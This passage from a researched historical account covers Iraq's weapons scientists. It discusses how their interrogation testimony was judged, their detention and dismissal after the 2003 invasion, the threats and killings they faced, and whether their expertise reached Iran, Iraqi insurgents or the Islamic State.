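But a witness who no longer fears Saddam may still lie or exaggerate to gain asylum, money or importance. Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who defected to the United States in 1998, claimed a leading role in designing Iraq's bomb, and a former colleague later documented many embellishments in Hamza's book. Before the war, a chemical engineer said that Iraq had built seven mobile plants for making biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group later judged the engineer's reliability "highly questionable." Testimony is safest to rely on when it leads to something inspectors can check, such as ground they can sample at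 Radwaniyah or a garden they can dig up.

### Questioning people in custody

After Saddam's fall, investigators had a second chance to question many of the same experts. These experts had feared Saddam most, but many were now in jail and afraid of prosecution. By March 2005 the coalition had detained 105 of the more than 300 people on its arrest list. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) was mostly interested in senior scientists, engineers and managers whom UN inspectors already knew, along with military, security and political leaders. It also found some important experts who were not on the list and talked voluntarily.

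Investigators checked detainees' accounts against one another, captured documents, physical evidence from sites and the accounts of Iraqis outside the jail. They got the best results when former UN inspectors joined the sessions, because someone who had known the programs for ten years was harder to deceive. Technical experts tended to cooperate. Detainees confirmed that Iraq had used VX in the war with Iran and nerve agent against the Shia uprising in Karbala in 1991. These admissions are more believable because the detainees had little to gain from making them.

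The Iraq Survey Group acknowledged that many detainees went through dozens of sessions with as many as four debriefers, who were often inexperienced and knew little about Iraq. The experts who supplied the questions sometimes stayed only a month or two. According to the group, its chaplain was the only member who served from the beginning until the drafting of the final report. Newcomers kept asking about what their predecessors had already covered. The detainees learned what the Americans wanted to know and settled on a "party line" that blamed everything on Kamel or on Saddam's son Qusay, both of whom were dead.

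They could also compare stories, because the coalition kept its senior prisoners together at Camp Cropper, near Baghdad, and let them mix. One regularly questioned the others after their sessions with investigators. Prisoners still had some reason to fear saying too much, because regime supporters might retaliate against them in the camp or after their release.

The debriefers followed military procedures meant for finding targets and protecting troops. If a detainee strayed into politics or strategy, many debriefers steered the conversation back to their written questions, and may have lost important information about how the regime worked. They recorded the answers in short reports that did not specifically identify sources and gave little context. One report recorded a detainee's praise for another but did not mention that the two were married. When investigators learned that a report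 was wrong, the original stayed on file uncorrected.

These problems make it risky to rely heavily on any single statement. For example, the Iraq Survey Group wrote in its chapter on biological weapons that it had found no sign of research on biological agents for weapons after 1991. In the same chapter, it wrote that debriefings indicated that Iraq had continued throughout the 1990s to research aflatoxin, an agent it had once put into weapons. One mid-level scientist said that a security service laboratory had made some in 1994 for testing on humans. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and the chapter does not resolve the contradiction.

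Saddam's own testimony raises a similar problem. He told his debriefer that he had deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq had weapons in order to deter Iran. This became a popular explanation for his behavior, but Pauly found no new evidence for it in the regime's captured records, which include recordings of Saddam's private meetings before the war, when he had no American audience to impress. The ISG thought that he talked mainly to shape his legacy. He may still have meant what he said about Iran, but his testimony alone does not prove it.

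The detainees' evidence is much stronger on the main question, whether Iraq still had weapons. A single detainee who knew of a stockpile could have revealed its location in exchange for better treatment, but none did. Some denials prove little because, as the ISG found, many very senior Iraqis had not known before the war whether Iraq had such weapons. Others who feared prosecution had reason to deny everything, and prisoners could agree on a story in the camp. But evidence they could not control supported their denials. Dozens of search missions found no significant stocks. The ISG's linguists had examined about a third of some 36 million scanned pages by September 2004, and those documents led to none either.

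### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer uses the term "cheater's dilemma" to explain why Iraq kept hiding things after it had destroyed the weapons. A government that has already cheated looks even less trustworthy if it confesses to more, but nobody believes it if it keeps denying. Confessing makes sense only if the government expects a reward.

Braut-Hegghammer traces the dilemma to a choice Kamel made in spring 1991. Senior weapons scientists advised him to disclose everything immediately, because they did not think they could hide programs with thousands of employees. He decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Inspectors caught the omissions within weeks. By October the CIA had concluded that Iraq was holding back mainly to keep its future options open rather than to cover up its past. She thinks this judgment was sensible at the time, but that nobody seriously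 revisited it when Iraq's behavior changed.

By 1995 Iraq's leaders were arguing openly about whether to admit to the biological program. Aziz wanted to admit to it and try to get sanctions lifted. Kamel objected that the chemical declarations had helped conceal the program, so an admission would reopen every other file. They compromised on a partial admission, which Iraq made that July. The CIA's postwar review, which Pauly quotes, called the release of the hidden documents after Kamel's defection a "genuine attempt to come clean." At the time, the release convinced Western governments that Iraq was a skilled liar.

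The missing Scud fuel is perhaps the clearest case. Iraq had documents on how it had used and destroyed the propellant, which might have helped settle one of UNSCOM's main unresolved questions. According to the CIA review, Saddam hid them because they also showed that Iraq had made its own oxidizer, the chemical that makes the fuel burn. Gudrun Harrer, whose history Milan quotes, makes the same point about a filament-winding machine, which can make parts for centrifuges. Inspectors seemed to have forgotten about the machine, and admitting to it would only have led them to ask what else Iraq had left out.

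The second part of Braut-Hegghammer's explanation is that Saddam could not make his subordinates cooperate. She describes ministers spending hours pleading with staff to believe that the order to help inspectors was genuine. Amin did the same in early 2003, and only some of his people complied. Senior officials did not fully believe Saddam either. In a recorded meeting in 1998, he told them he feared they might think Iraq still had hidden weapons, and insisted there was "not even one screw."

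Officials could raise suspicion even by following orders. In late 2002 they were instructed never to mention nerve gas in any communication. They had no stockpile to hide, and the instruction was meant to keep them from saying anything that might sound like a violation, but to outsiders it looked like an attempt to remove evidence.

Taha's case fits the account of poor control better than it fits the dilemma. Her team kept the secret from its own government, so Iraq's leaders may never have had the chance to weigh the consequences of confessing. Obeidi's case is mixed. He hid the parts on orders in 1991, when by his account Saddam had just told him to resume the centrifuge program. That looks like ordinary cheating. His later silence could have come from the dilemma, from fear or from self-interest. The theory is therefore better at explaining why Iraq kept concealing things than why it started.

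Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. He argues that the United States never convinced Saddam that he would benefit from being honest. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and Saddam's advisers heard her. The criticism is fair, though it applies less to Taha, who kept quiet because of what Saddam might do to her.

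### Would more candor have prevented the war?

The ISG believed that hiding the anthrax at Radwaniyah had "disastrous consequences" because it ruled out any chance of the UN accepting Iraq's account of its biological program. The remaining questions may also have been solvable. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Blix thought that proposals from al-Saadi and his colleagues in early 2003 could have been carried out within months. If Taha had told UNMOVIC about Radwaniyah that January, inspectors could have taken samples there. They probably could not have worked out how much anthrax she had dumped, but Powell would have had a harder time presenting the gap in Iraq's account as proof of a stockpile.

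Whether a convincing confession would have stopped the invasion depends on why the United States wanted to invade. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides historians into two camps. One holds that the George W. Bush administration went to war mainly because it feared that Iraq had weapons and ties to terrorists, in which case a confession might have mattered. It would have mattered much less if the other camp is right that the aim was to preserve and extend American dominance.

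Pauly concludes that Saddam could not have prevented the invasion. Bush said in April 2002 that he had decided Saddam had to go, and in March 2003 he said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. Those remarks make it unlikely that a confession from Taha that winter would have stopped the invasion. It might have strengthened the governments on the Security Council that wanted to give inspectors more time, but it would also have given Washington another false Iraqi declaration to cite. Candor had a much better chance of working in 1991, when Kamel's scientists recommended it, because Iraq still had the weapons and could have let inspectors count them.

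By 2003 many of the scientists did not think the inspectors' questions were sincere. After the invasion, a former American inspector joined the questioning of some of them and tried once more to reconcile the old figures for what Iraq had made and destroyed. This surprised the scientists, who had assumed the figures were only a pretext.

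## What happened to the scientists after the invasion?

Most of Iraq's weapons experts spent little or no time in American custody. Far more lost their jobs, went into hiding or left the country. In October 2004 the Los Angeles Times, in *Iraq's 'Nuclear Mastermind' Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit*, tried to account for about 500 scientists whom US officials considered the core of the old programs. Up to eight were still in jail, and about 70 worked in two American-funded programs in Baghdad. Others were teaching, had jobs in Iraqi companies or ministries, or had moved to other Arab countries, but the newspaper had no figures for those groups. It reported that many people had vanished, including the two top deputies of Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge program.

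### The arrest list

Before the war, the US military's Central Command and several intelligence agencies compiled an arrest list, each using its own criteria. They listed some people for keeping Saddam in power or for past crimes, and others for their ability to influence the fighting. They included weapons experts mainly because they expected Iraq to have banned weapons and wanted to find those weapons before anyone used them on coalition troops.

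The list had more than 300 names according to the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), or 200 according to the Los Angeles Times. The US government published only the top 55, whose faces appeared on a deck of playing cards. General al-Saadi, who had dealt with the UN inspectors, was number 32. Obeidi was number 66, so his name was not published.

An engineer who was not on the most-wanted list still could not tell whether he was wanted. The authorities had announced that people involved in the weapons programs might face arrest and prosecution, and troops were detaining many Iraqis who were not on the list. Hiding was therefore sensible even for people the coalition had no interest in. The Iraq Survey Group reported that experts at virtually every level tried to hide, and that many succeeded.

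Almost all the best-known weapons figures were caught or gave themselves up, many expecting to be home soon. Secrecy about who was on the list probably did more damage among less prominent figures. In spring 2004 Duelfer told senators, "We have yet to identify the most critical people in any programmatic effort," according to The Washington Times (2004). Publishing every name would have warned the people on the list, but it would also have let thousands of others know they could go home, provided troops kept to the list.

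By March 2005 the coalition had detained 105 of the people on the list. Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005) described them as weapons suspects who were all still in custody, but the ISG's figure appears to cover everyone on the list detained since the invasion, including generals and politicians. The list included technocrats and even opponents of Saddam, and the coalition released some weapons figures within months after concluding that it had detained them by mistake. The ISG does not say how many.

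### Held without charge

American forces began rounding up scores of scientists, engineers and technicians in April 2003 and had freed most of them by January 2004, according to NNBW's *David Kay, Hans Blix question U.S. detention of a dozen Iraqi scientists*. That September a military spokesman, Barry Johnson, said between eight and twelve were still detained, "depending on how you count." The table shows what happened to five of the detainees.

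| Detainee | Role under Saddam | Entered custody | Left custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir al-Saadi | Presidential adviser and liaison with the inspectors | 12 April 2003 | 2005 |
| Mohammed Alazmirli | Chemist who advised the intelligence service | 25 April 2003 | Died 31 January 2004 |
| Rihab Taha | Head of the work on biological agents | 12 May 2003 | 17 December 2005 |
| Huda Ammash | Microbiologist and senior Baath Party official | May 2003 | 17 December 2005 |
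| Mahmud Faraj Bilal al-Samarrai | Former deputy head of the chemical weapons program | 2003 | April 2012 |

Al-Saadi was the first person on the list to surrender. Before troops took him away, he told German television that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and that time would prove him right. By July some occupation officials had recommended his release to the Pentagon three times, according to friends cited in a newspaper column that Talking Points Memo quotes. The following March, in a heavily redacted paper on whether to free him, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it still wanted to resolve "loose ends" in his statements. Kay, by contrast, said that by December 2003 the detained scientists had no substantial new intelligence to offer. Interrogators could presumably have questioned al-Saadi about the loose ends without keeping him in jail, since the ISG later found that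 the detainees were willing to keep talking.

He was freed in 2005, according to a letter by al-Samarrai cited in emptywheel's *Scientist Who Destroyed Iraq's Chemical Weapons the Last to Be Freed* (2012). The month is uncertain because a British minister told Parliament that the Americans had released him in January, but a US State Department official denied in June that he was free.

Officials gave several reasons for holding the remaining scientists. In September 2004, for example, Johnson cited a Security Council resolution that let US-led forces intern people who threatened Iraq's security, but he did not say what threat the scientists posed. Amnesty International said that holding them indefinitely without charge appeared to violate international law. Blix said that al-Saadi had always told him there were no weapons, and that this "should not be held against him because he told the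 truth."

Cockburn (2004), in *Iraqi scientists detained despite lack of WMD*, reports a less flattering explanation from an Iraqi government source, who said the Americans feared that freeing the scientists would look like an admission that Iraq had no banned weapons. This was one unnamed person's view, and most of the scientists were already free when Kay told Congress in January 2004 that the weapons did not exist. It might still explain the treatment of the few famous prisoners, whose release would have made headlines. Kidnappers who had just beheaded two American hostages were also demanding the release of women prisoners, and the US military said Taha and Ammash were the only women it held, so freeing them then would have looked like giving in.

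Duelfer wrote in March 2005 that the weapons investigation gave no further reason to hold many of the detainees. Ammash had been in custody for almost two years by then, and in August 2005 her lawyer said he had never been allowed to contact her. Hunter and Salama report in *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire* that Rod Barton, the former ISG adviser, called it "outrageous" that she was still in custody, because the biological program she was accused of restarting in the 1990s had not existed.

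When the Americans released her and Taha, the US commander and ambassador said that the freed prisoners no longer posed a threat, so there was "no legal basis" for holding them, as Dawn's *Iraqi govt hints at rearresting Saddam aides* reports. Johnson now said that many of the detainees had originally been held as war crimes suspects and material witnesses, according to The Daily Star's *'Dr Anthrax' among dozens ex-Saddam officials freed* (2005). Neither statement explained what threat Taha had posed in September 2004 that no longer existed in December 2005.

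Al-Samarrai, who had supervised the secret destruction of chemical and biological munitions in 1991, was held more than six years longer. An Iraqi tribunal ordered his release in 2012 after finding no charges to bring, according to Khaleej Times' *Iraq orders 15 Saddam-era officials to be freed* (2012). In his letter he wrote that he had surrendered to the CIA on 2 March 2003, before the war. emptywheel suggests that the US kept him locked up to hide this early surrender. The theory depends on the March date, which may be a mistake, since the Khaleej Times reports that he surrendered in May. Jailing him also didn't keep what he knew about the weapons secret, because the ISG published his account in 2004.

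Alazmirli died in custody. The Los Angeles Times' *Suspicion Surrounds Death of Iraqi Scientist in U.S. Custody* (2004) reports that soldiers came to his house looking for weapons of mass destruction, and that he gave himself up the next day. In January 2004 an American official told his family that he faced no charges and that the Americans needed him only as a witness. He died less than three weeks later, but his family did not find out until 17 February. The American death certificate gave natural causes. An Iraqi doctor who performed an autopsy at the family's request found a fractured skull and concluded that a blunt-force injury had killed him. This contradicts the certificate but does not prove that anyone beat him, because the doctor said a blow, a fall or a car accident could cause such an injury. The US military declined to comment.

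### Hunting the scientists or hiring them

Two months after the fall of Baghdad, Wolfsthal argued in *Stop Hunting Iraqi Scientists and Start Recruiting Them* (2003) that the arrests were making the danger worse, because scientists on the run might sell their skills or reveal where materials were hidden. He proposed a formal amnesty for most of them in return for cooperation, along with civilian work. For example, chemical weapons experts could help rebuild the petrochemical industry and biologists work in pharmaceuticals. His model was the former Soviet Union, where foreign-funded science centers had helped more than 50,000 weapons scientists find peaceful work. He would have excluded the programs' top managers and anyone responsible for using chemical weapons against Iran or the Kurds.

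The US government was open to giving the scientists jobs. That same month, John Bolton, the State Department's top arms control official, told a House committee that scientists and technicians were the biggest threat left over from Iraq's weapons programs. He said officials planned to move them into civilian work "once the exploitation phase is over", meaning after the search for weapons and information. So Bolton and Wolfsthal disagreed mainly about the order of these steps. Under Bolton's plan, the scientists had to come forward while they still had reason to fear arrest and before anyone could offer them a job.

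The case for questioning people first was stronger in June 2003 than it looks now. If Iraq had had a hidden stockpile, a chemist who knew its location would have been dangerous even if the United States paid him a salary, and the threat of prosecution might have made him talk. The Pentagon was also under attack for failing to seize scientists and sites quickly enough. But the amnesty Wolfsthal proposed also required cooperation, and it would have given people in hiding a reason to come forward. Hunter and Salama report that officials won scientists' confidence much more successfully when they kept their distance from the military. Those officials were not neutral, because they had wanted to run the interviews themselves, but Obeidi's arrest after he came forward supports their view.

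Wolfsthal's exclusions would probably have left Taha and al-Saadi in jail. Kay thought senior Baath Party officials should get fair trials to decide whether they were to blame. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, said the scientists had little choice and were no more accountable than weapons scientists elsewhere. Refusal was possible, but the consequences would have deterred most scientists. Hussein Shahristani, a nuclear scientist, refused to work on a bomb in the late 1970s, and Saddam's government tortured him and imprisoned him for 11 years.

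### Orders 1, 2 and 75

The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), which governed Iraq until June 2004, dismissed far more scientists than it arrested. Smallwood and Liimatainen describe the combined effect of the three CPA orders that mattered most.

Order 1, issued in May 2003, banned high-ranking members of the Baath Party from any government job. The ban covered many senior people in the Military Industrialization Commission and the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, including senior weapons experts. The Iraqi state had owned the arms companies and run the main laboratories and universities, so the ban closed off most jobs that used their training. The National Monitoring Directorate survived the invasion, but an official there told the ISG that former weapons experts got only lesser positions because of the policy against Baathists.

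In Order 2, also from May 2003, the CPA dissolved the army and other institutions of Saddam's state, including the Atomic Energy Commission. Most of the commission's employees later moved to a new Ministry of Science and Technology. By December that ministry employed about 9,000 former employees of the military and the weapons programs, according to The Washington Times (2003).

In spring 2004, Order 75 "realigned" the companies of the Military Industrialization Commission. Some of their staff got jobs at the science ministry. About 50,000 others ended up under the Ministry of Finance, which paid them little and gave them almost nothing to do. Most of the chemists and missile engineers had worked for the commission's companies, so they probably fared worse than the nuclear scientists.

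The vast majority of the 50,000 employees had made conventional weapons or civilian goods, but the group also included most of Iraq's weapons experts. Even if it had included all 1,100 core experts in the highest estimate, they would have been only about one in 45 employees. The CPA could have kept paying everyone, at great cost, or tried to pick out the experts, which UN inspectors had struggled to do for years.

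### Looted workplaces

Even experts the government was willing to employ often had nowhere to work. In the weeks after Saddam fell, looters stripped most of the military companies, along with government research centers and university laboratories. They took equipment and furniture, then doors, windows and wiring. Muthanna and Fallujah, the old centers of chemical weapons production, were razed, and people carried off many of the buildings piece by piece.

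The best survey came from the ISG, which in autumn 2004 visited 16 of 45 sites suspected of having equipment useful for nuclear work. About two-thirds of the sites it visited had been destroyed or were not operating. Squatters occupied one warehouse complex, and US forces occupied another site. The sample was small, and poor security ended the visits, so the share may have been different at the other sites.

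Some of the missing equipment may have survived. Officials at the National Monitoring Directorate said that managers and employees had taken machines away to protect them from bombs and looters, as they had in earlier wars. The officials also said that laboratory equipment was on sale in Baghdad's markets, and they suspected it had come from industrial sites.

The five fully operating sites were all engineering or manufacturing plants, and each had armed guards. At one, the Dhu al-Fiqar factory, the ISG found about 70,000 aluminum tubes of the kind the United States had cited in its case for war. Employees were cutting them up for private customers.

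### Threats and killings

In October 2003 Kay told CNN that one scientist had been killed "immediately after talking to us" and that another had survived six bullets. Others reported continuing threats. Kay said the ISG thought one man had been killed for talking to it.

By August 2004, according to The Washington Times, hostile fire had killed at least four scientists who had talked to the ISG, and press reports put the number as high as nine. Even the count of four may be too high, because the newspaper wrote that Kay had spoken of two deaths, but according to the CNN interview, the second man survived. The newspaper also described two other deaths. Majid Hussein Ali, a prominent nuclear scientist whom the ISG had questioned, was found dead in 2004, shot twice in the back. An unnamed chemical weapons expert died when insurgents fired mortars into Abu Ghraib prison, where he was being held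 for the ISG.

The expert's death at Abu Ghraib is weak evidence of a campaign against scientists. One American source suspected that insurgents knew where he was, but an intelligence official thought the mortar strike was a lucky shot because insurgents rarely aimed well. The prison also had no shelters for detainees, so the coalition could not protect a potential witness it was holding there.

Insurgents attacked Iraqis for working with the coalition. Smallwood and Liimatainen say that contact with the Americans made weapons experts more visible to insurgents and that some were threatened or killed, but they give no total. Steve Buyer, a Republican congressman, took the killings as proof that Saddam's supporters were still hiding something. The ISG never found a stockpile that would support this, and the experts' contact with the coalition is a simpler explanation.

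The victims also included people with no connection to weapons, such as professors of history and Arabic. The counts below come from Hunter and Salama, except the last, which is from the ISG.

| Reported victims | Period | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 doctors killed, more than 300 other specialists abducted | Two years to May 2005 | A report that led the Health Ministry to set up a protection committee |
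| At least 58 professors, 150 doctors and dozens of scientists killed | April 2003 to September 2005 | Ahmed Moosa, an engineering professor in Baghdad |
| 146 professors killed | Two years to September 2005 | Ministry of Higher Education |
| More than 1,000 professionals and intellectuals killed | To March 2004 | Press reports, which the ISG did not vouch for |

These figures are hard to reconcile. In the same month, one source counted at least 58 dead professors and a second counted 146. The highest total covers less than a year, while the others cover two years or more. Some of the differences may come from how each source defined a professional, but nobody seems to have published a list of names that would resolve them.

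The motives are as uncertain as the totals. Kay thought that kidnappers chose scientists because they looked rich, and one prominent doctor allegedly paid a ransom of $1 million. An Iraqi analyst in London blamed Iranian-backed militias for murdering academics, while Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, doubted that insurgents had any reason to kill them. Without reliable counts, or even an agreed number of weapons experts, it is impossible to say whether a former weapons scientist was in more danger than a heart surgeon. But the few cases linked to the ISG suggest that talking to it was itself risky.

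### Leaving Iraq

Experts who left Iraq had much the same reasons as other professionals, including crime, kidnapping and better jobs abroad. Many had studied in Europe or the United States, and some had dual citizenship or permanent residence there through marriage or family. The ISG thought many scientists would probably prefer the West, though some had been moving to other Arab countries for years. Ja'far, the former head of the nuclear weapons project, went to the United Arab Emirates.

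The United States helped very few of the scientists leave. Obeidi was the only weapons scientist the CIA was known to have brought to America by October 2004. The agency also flew in eight of his relatives and housed the family in three apartments in Virginia, where he looked for work and tried to patent some of his research. Albright, the former inspector who had helped him, wanted the United States to get more scientists out instead of trying to keep them in Iraq. Leaving would have protected them from reprisals, but Iraq would have lost people it needed. Ja'far, for example, had helped restore the country's electricity and oil refineries after the 1991 war.

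Taha and Ammash apparently had to leave Iraq as a condition of their release. Badia Aref, a lawyer for Ammash and other detainees, said that the Iraqi government had issued passports on condition that the former prisoners stay away for at least three years. Iraq's national security adviser nevertheless threatened to arrest them again, and Jordan refused to let them pass through. A week after their release, they appeared to be still under American protection, possibly at Baghdad airport, where they had been imprisoned.

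Nobody knows how many weapons experts left Iraq. In December 2003 the State Department said it had anecdotal evidence that some had fled but no estimate of the number.

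## Did Iraqi weapons expertise reach other states or armed groups?

Some Iraqi weapons expertise reached the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. The group recruited an engineer from Saddam's chemical weapons program and, by one participant's account, at least one technician. Officials also suspected that experts had gone to work for Iran and other states, but there is no good public evidence that any joined a foreign weapons program.

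For each main case, the table shows whether the person came from Saddam's weapons programs and, separately, whether they helped a foreign state or an armed group.

| Person | Alleged recipient | Link to the old programs | Evidence of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modher al-Tamimi, missile designer | Iran | Certain | Weak: unnamed officials said he had fled there, but he gave interviews a month later, apparently in Baghdad |
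| Unnamed rocket scientist | Iran | Likely | Weak: one allegation of smuggling |
| Taja Mohammad al-Jabori, military scientist | Hamas | Unclear | Weak: a police claim that others dispute |
| Two chemists of the al-Abud network | Iraqi insurgents | None known | Strong |
| Abu Malik, chemical weapons engineer | Islamic State | Strong | Strong |
| Suleiman al-Afari, geologist | Islamic State | Reports conflict | Strong, including his own account |

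### The Iraq Survey Group's judgment

In March 2005 the Iraq Survey Group wrote that it had "only very limited reporting" that hostile states were recruiting Iraqi weapons scientists, and no reports that any had joined a weapons program. It knew of one scientist from the pre-1991 programs who had helped insurgents or terrorists, but it did not name the person or describe the help. It had more reports of insurgents getting help from Iraqis with general training in chemistry or biology.

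The ISG thought the danger of Iraqi expertise spreading was small and shrinking, because the experts' skills had been fading since 1991 and few of them had ever had rare skills, such as designing critical parts of a bomb. Foreign governments might also be reluctant to rely on outsiders whose loyalty they doubted.

The argument that skills faded is weakest for missiles, because Iraq's engineers kept building short-range ones until the invasion. Sabah Abdul Noor, a metallurgist on the old nuclear bomb project, told Gellman (2004), in *Iraq's Arsenal Was Only on Paper*, that he and his colleagues also still had their knowledge. He said they would have had to start "from less than zero" because inspectors had destroyed their equipment and Iraq could not import replacements. A foreign government with its own equipment could have given them what they lacked.

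Distrust of foreigners is a better argument, at least for Iran. Many of Iraq's missile engineers had worked on the weapons that Iraq fired at Tehran in 1988, so Iranian officials had good reason to keep them away from secret work. The scientists may not have wanted to go either. Raymond Zilinskas, a researcher at the Monterey Institute in California, told the Christian Science Monitor that they wanted the respect of other scientists and would avoid Iran and North Korea if they could, "because that's not where the good science is done" (*A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq*).

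Former inspectors disagreed about how much the experts had to offer. According to Hunter and Salama, David Kay thought a government that wanted nuclear help would do better with the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuge technology. Kay also said that most of Iraq's neighbors were generally more advanced in all three kinds of weapons. Scott Ritter doubted that scientists who had never made efficient weapons for Iraq could do much for anyone else. But Jonathan Tucker said Iraq had a couple of hundred really good scientists, particularly in missiles. He thought Iraq's chemical and biological work was good enough to interest other countries, though not state of the art.

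These views are easier to reconcile if an expert's value depends on who recruits him. A state with its own chemical industry would gain little from a man who had run a mustard gas plant in the 1980s, but a group starting from nothing might gain a lot. The ISG's warning that even one or two experts could matter applies mainly to such groups.

### The missile designer and Iran

The best-known report of a defection to another state was about Modher Sadeq-Saba al-Tamimi, who designed the Al Samoud missile that inspectors destroyed in March 2003. That November, the Associated Press' *AP exclusive* (2003) cited American officers involved in the weapons hunt as saying he had fled to Iran. Two American investigators believed he had crossed the border on foot at least two months after US troops took Baghdad. Nobody claimed to know what he was doing in Iran.

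A month later, in December, the American reporter Gellman interviewed Tamimi three times, for five hours in all. Gellman's article has a Baghdad dateline and does not mention a flight to Iran. Tamimi may have gone to Iran and come back, or the investigators may have been wrong. In either case, he apparently had not settled into a job in Iran's missile program.

Tamimi had secrets he could have sold. While inspectors were away, he had made concept drawings and calculations for a family of larger missiles, the largest meant to fly six times as far as the Al Samoud. When the war began, he had the designs in his pocket on two compact discs. But Western experts who reviewed his answers for Gellman thought a successful flight test was about six years away, if the missile worked at all. Tamimi had not worked out how to ignite five engines at the same instant, and he relied on decades-old Russian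 textbooks and unsophisticated software written in Baghdad.

Iran already had a successful missile program, so it probably did not need these drawings. Tamimi himself might have been more useful. A European rocket scientist said he would make "a very good design engineer" in his own country, and Tamimi also knew how to buy Russian gyroscopes on the black market.

In 2005, the ISG mentioned a similar allegation that members of the Supreme Council for Islamic Revolution in Iraq, a Shia party, had smuggled an Iraqi rocket scientist into Iran at the request of Iran's intelligence ministry. The ISG did not identify the scientist, so this may be a second report of the Tamimi case rather than a separate one. The allegation is unconfirmed, and the ISG did not report that the scientist went on to build missiles in Iran.

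Iraqi prosecutors also accused an official of negotiating to sell Iran machine tools from Al Karama, the company where Tamimi had worked. The sale never went through. A court acquitted the official, but a higher court ordered a retrial. Even if true, the charge would not show that Iran hired Al Karama's engineers.

### Syria, Sudan and the Philippines

Kay said in October 2003 that senior Iraqi officials and scientists had moved to Jordan and Syria before, during and after the invasion. Both governments denied sheltering wanted Iraqis, and Kay gave no names. That December, Tucker also named Sudan as a destination. These reports are weak evidence that weapons expertise spread, because many Iraqi professionals were leaving for safety or for ordinary jobs.

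The case of Taja Mohammad al-Jabori shows that such allegations are hard to judge even when the suspect is named. Years after the invasion, police in the Philippines detained him. The national police chief said that he had admitted belonging to Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement, and that he had improved its rockets. The New Arab's *Who is Saddam-era scientist 'detained for Hamas links'?* cites Iraqi government sources who said he had been a specialist in military technology under Saddam, had fled to Syria in 2004 after a wave of assassinations, and was the victim of an Israeli fabrication. An unnamed Hamas official also blamed Israeli intelligence. The New Arab could not verify any of this, and nobody said whether he had worked on banned or conventional weapons.

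### What an absence of reports can prove

The American officials looking for Iraq's weapons had no way of tracking the scientists they had met. "They could leave Baghdad tomorrow and we'd never know," a senior official told the Associated Press in 2003. A year later a State Department official was more confident, according to Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain*. The department had identified 400 to 500 relevant people, and the official said its programs had "identified and engaged" the overwhelming majority. "Engaged" could have meant a single meeting, since only about 70 people were working in American-funded programs in Baghdad at the time.

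Although nobody reported a recruitment, a few Iraqi experts could have joined foreign weapons programs undetected. Suppose five had joined, and American intelligence had a one in five chance of finding out about each of them. There would be a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of no reports. With twenty such experts, the chance would be about 1 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the ISG's finding is good evidence against a large movement of experts into foreign programs and poor evidence against a few cases, which is what the ISG was worried about.

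The silence deserves more weight partly because the Bush administration had gone to war over these weapons and failed to find them. Officials would have welcomed evidence that an Iraqi bomb designer was working in Iran, so any who had it would probably have told somebody. But the ISG's judgment covers only the first two years after the invasion, and the most serious known case came nearly a decade later.

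### The al-Abud network

In March 2004 an American patrol raided a laboratory in a Baghdad market and found a chemist who had made a small amount of ricin, a plant toxin. He was working for insurgents based in Fallujah. Investigators called the group the al-Abud network, after the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *The Other Weapons Threat in Iraq* describes what the ISG learned about the network.

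In December 2003, a group of Iraqi insurgents hired an inexperienced young chemist to make a nerve agent and mustard gas, but he failed at both. They then hired a second young chemist, who owned a laboratory and worked for money, but he also failed to make mustard gas. Together the two men produced ricin, though only enough to cause isolated casualties. The group also filled nine mortar rounds with a poisonous mixture, but the explosion would have destroyed the mixture. By June 2004 the Iraq Survey Group had caught the chemists and their suppliers, but the insurgent group's leaders and financiers were still free.

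Neither chemist had any known tie to Saddam's weapons programs, even though the insurgents were unusually well placed to find someone who did. Most of the insurgents belonged to Jaish-e-Muhammad, which consisted largely of former Baath Party members, including intelligence and security officers. A businessman who had dealt with Saddam's military and intelligence service financed the work. If people with those connections had to hire a beginner, the veterans of the chemical program were probably unwilling to help, in hiding or hard to identify.

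Duelfer told senators that the case showed how "the dangerous expertise developed by the previous regime could be transferred to other hands." The network had not obtained any such expertise, and months of work by two trained chemists had not produced a usable chemical weapon. The ISG thought the second chemist could plausibly have succeeded with more time and experience, which suggests that a veteran of the former regime's weapons program would mostly have saved the group time.

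Other insurgents seem to have been no better supplied. One captured in Fallujah said, "If we had chemical weapons, we would have used them." Insurgents did attack coalition troops with two old chemical rounds, but the ISG believed they had mistaken the rounds for ordinary shells.

### Al-Qaeda in Iraq

In September 2006 Abu Hamza al-Muhajir, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, released an audio message urging scientists, including chemists, physicists and nuclear specialists, to join his group. The message is evidence that the group wanted experts, but it does not show that any responded.

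From October 2006, bombers in western Iraq added chlorine, a common industrial chemical, to vehicle bombs, which did not require weapons scientists. Strack (2017) writes in *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* that the chlorine made the bombs no deadlier than the explosives alone would have been. The attacks stopped in 2007 after the arrest of a leader.

The jihadists' interest in chemical weapons did not come from Saddam's scientists either. Strack traces it to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the Jordanian who founded al-Qaeda in Iraq and whose followers were experimenting with toxins in Afghanistan before the 2001 American invasion. According to Orton (2016), the organization created a post for weapons development in late 2003 and first gave it to a Lebanese Kurd.

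### How the Islamic State made mustard gas

Al-Qaeda in Iraq later grew into the Islamic State, which captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014. The group took over the University of Mosul and used its laboratories, equipment and chemicals to produce weapons, according to *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq* by UNITAD, a UN team that gathered evidence of the group's crimes. For the first year the Islamic State used chlorine and other industrial chemicals. In July 2015 it began firing mustard gas in mortar rounds. Strack calls it the first non-state group to make a banned chemical agent and deliver it by projectile.

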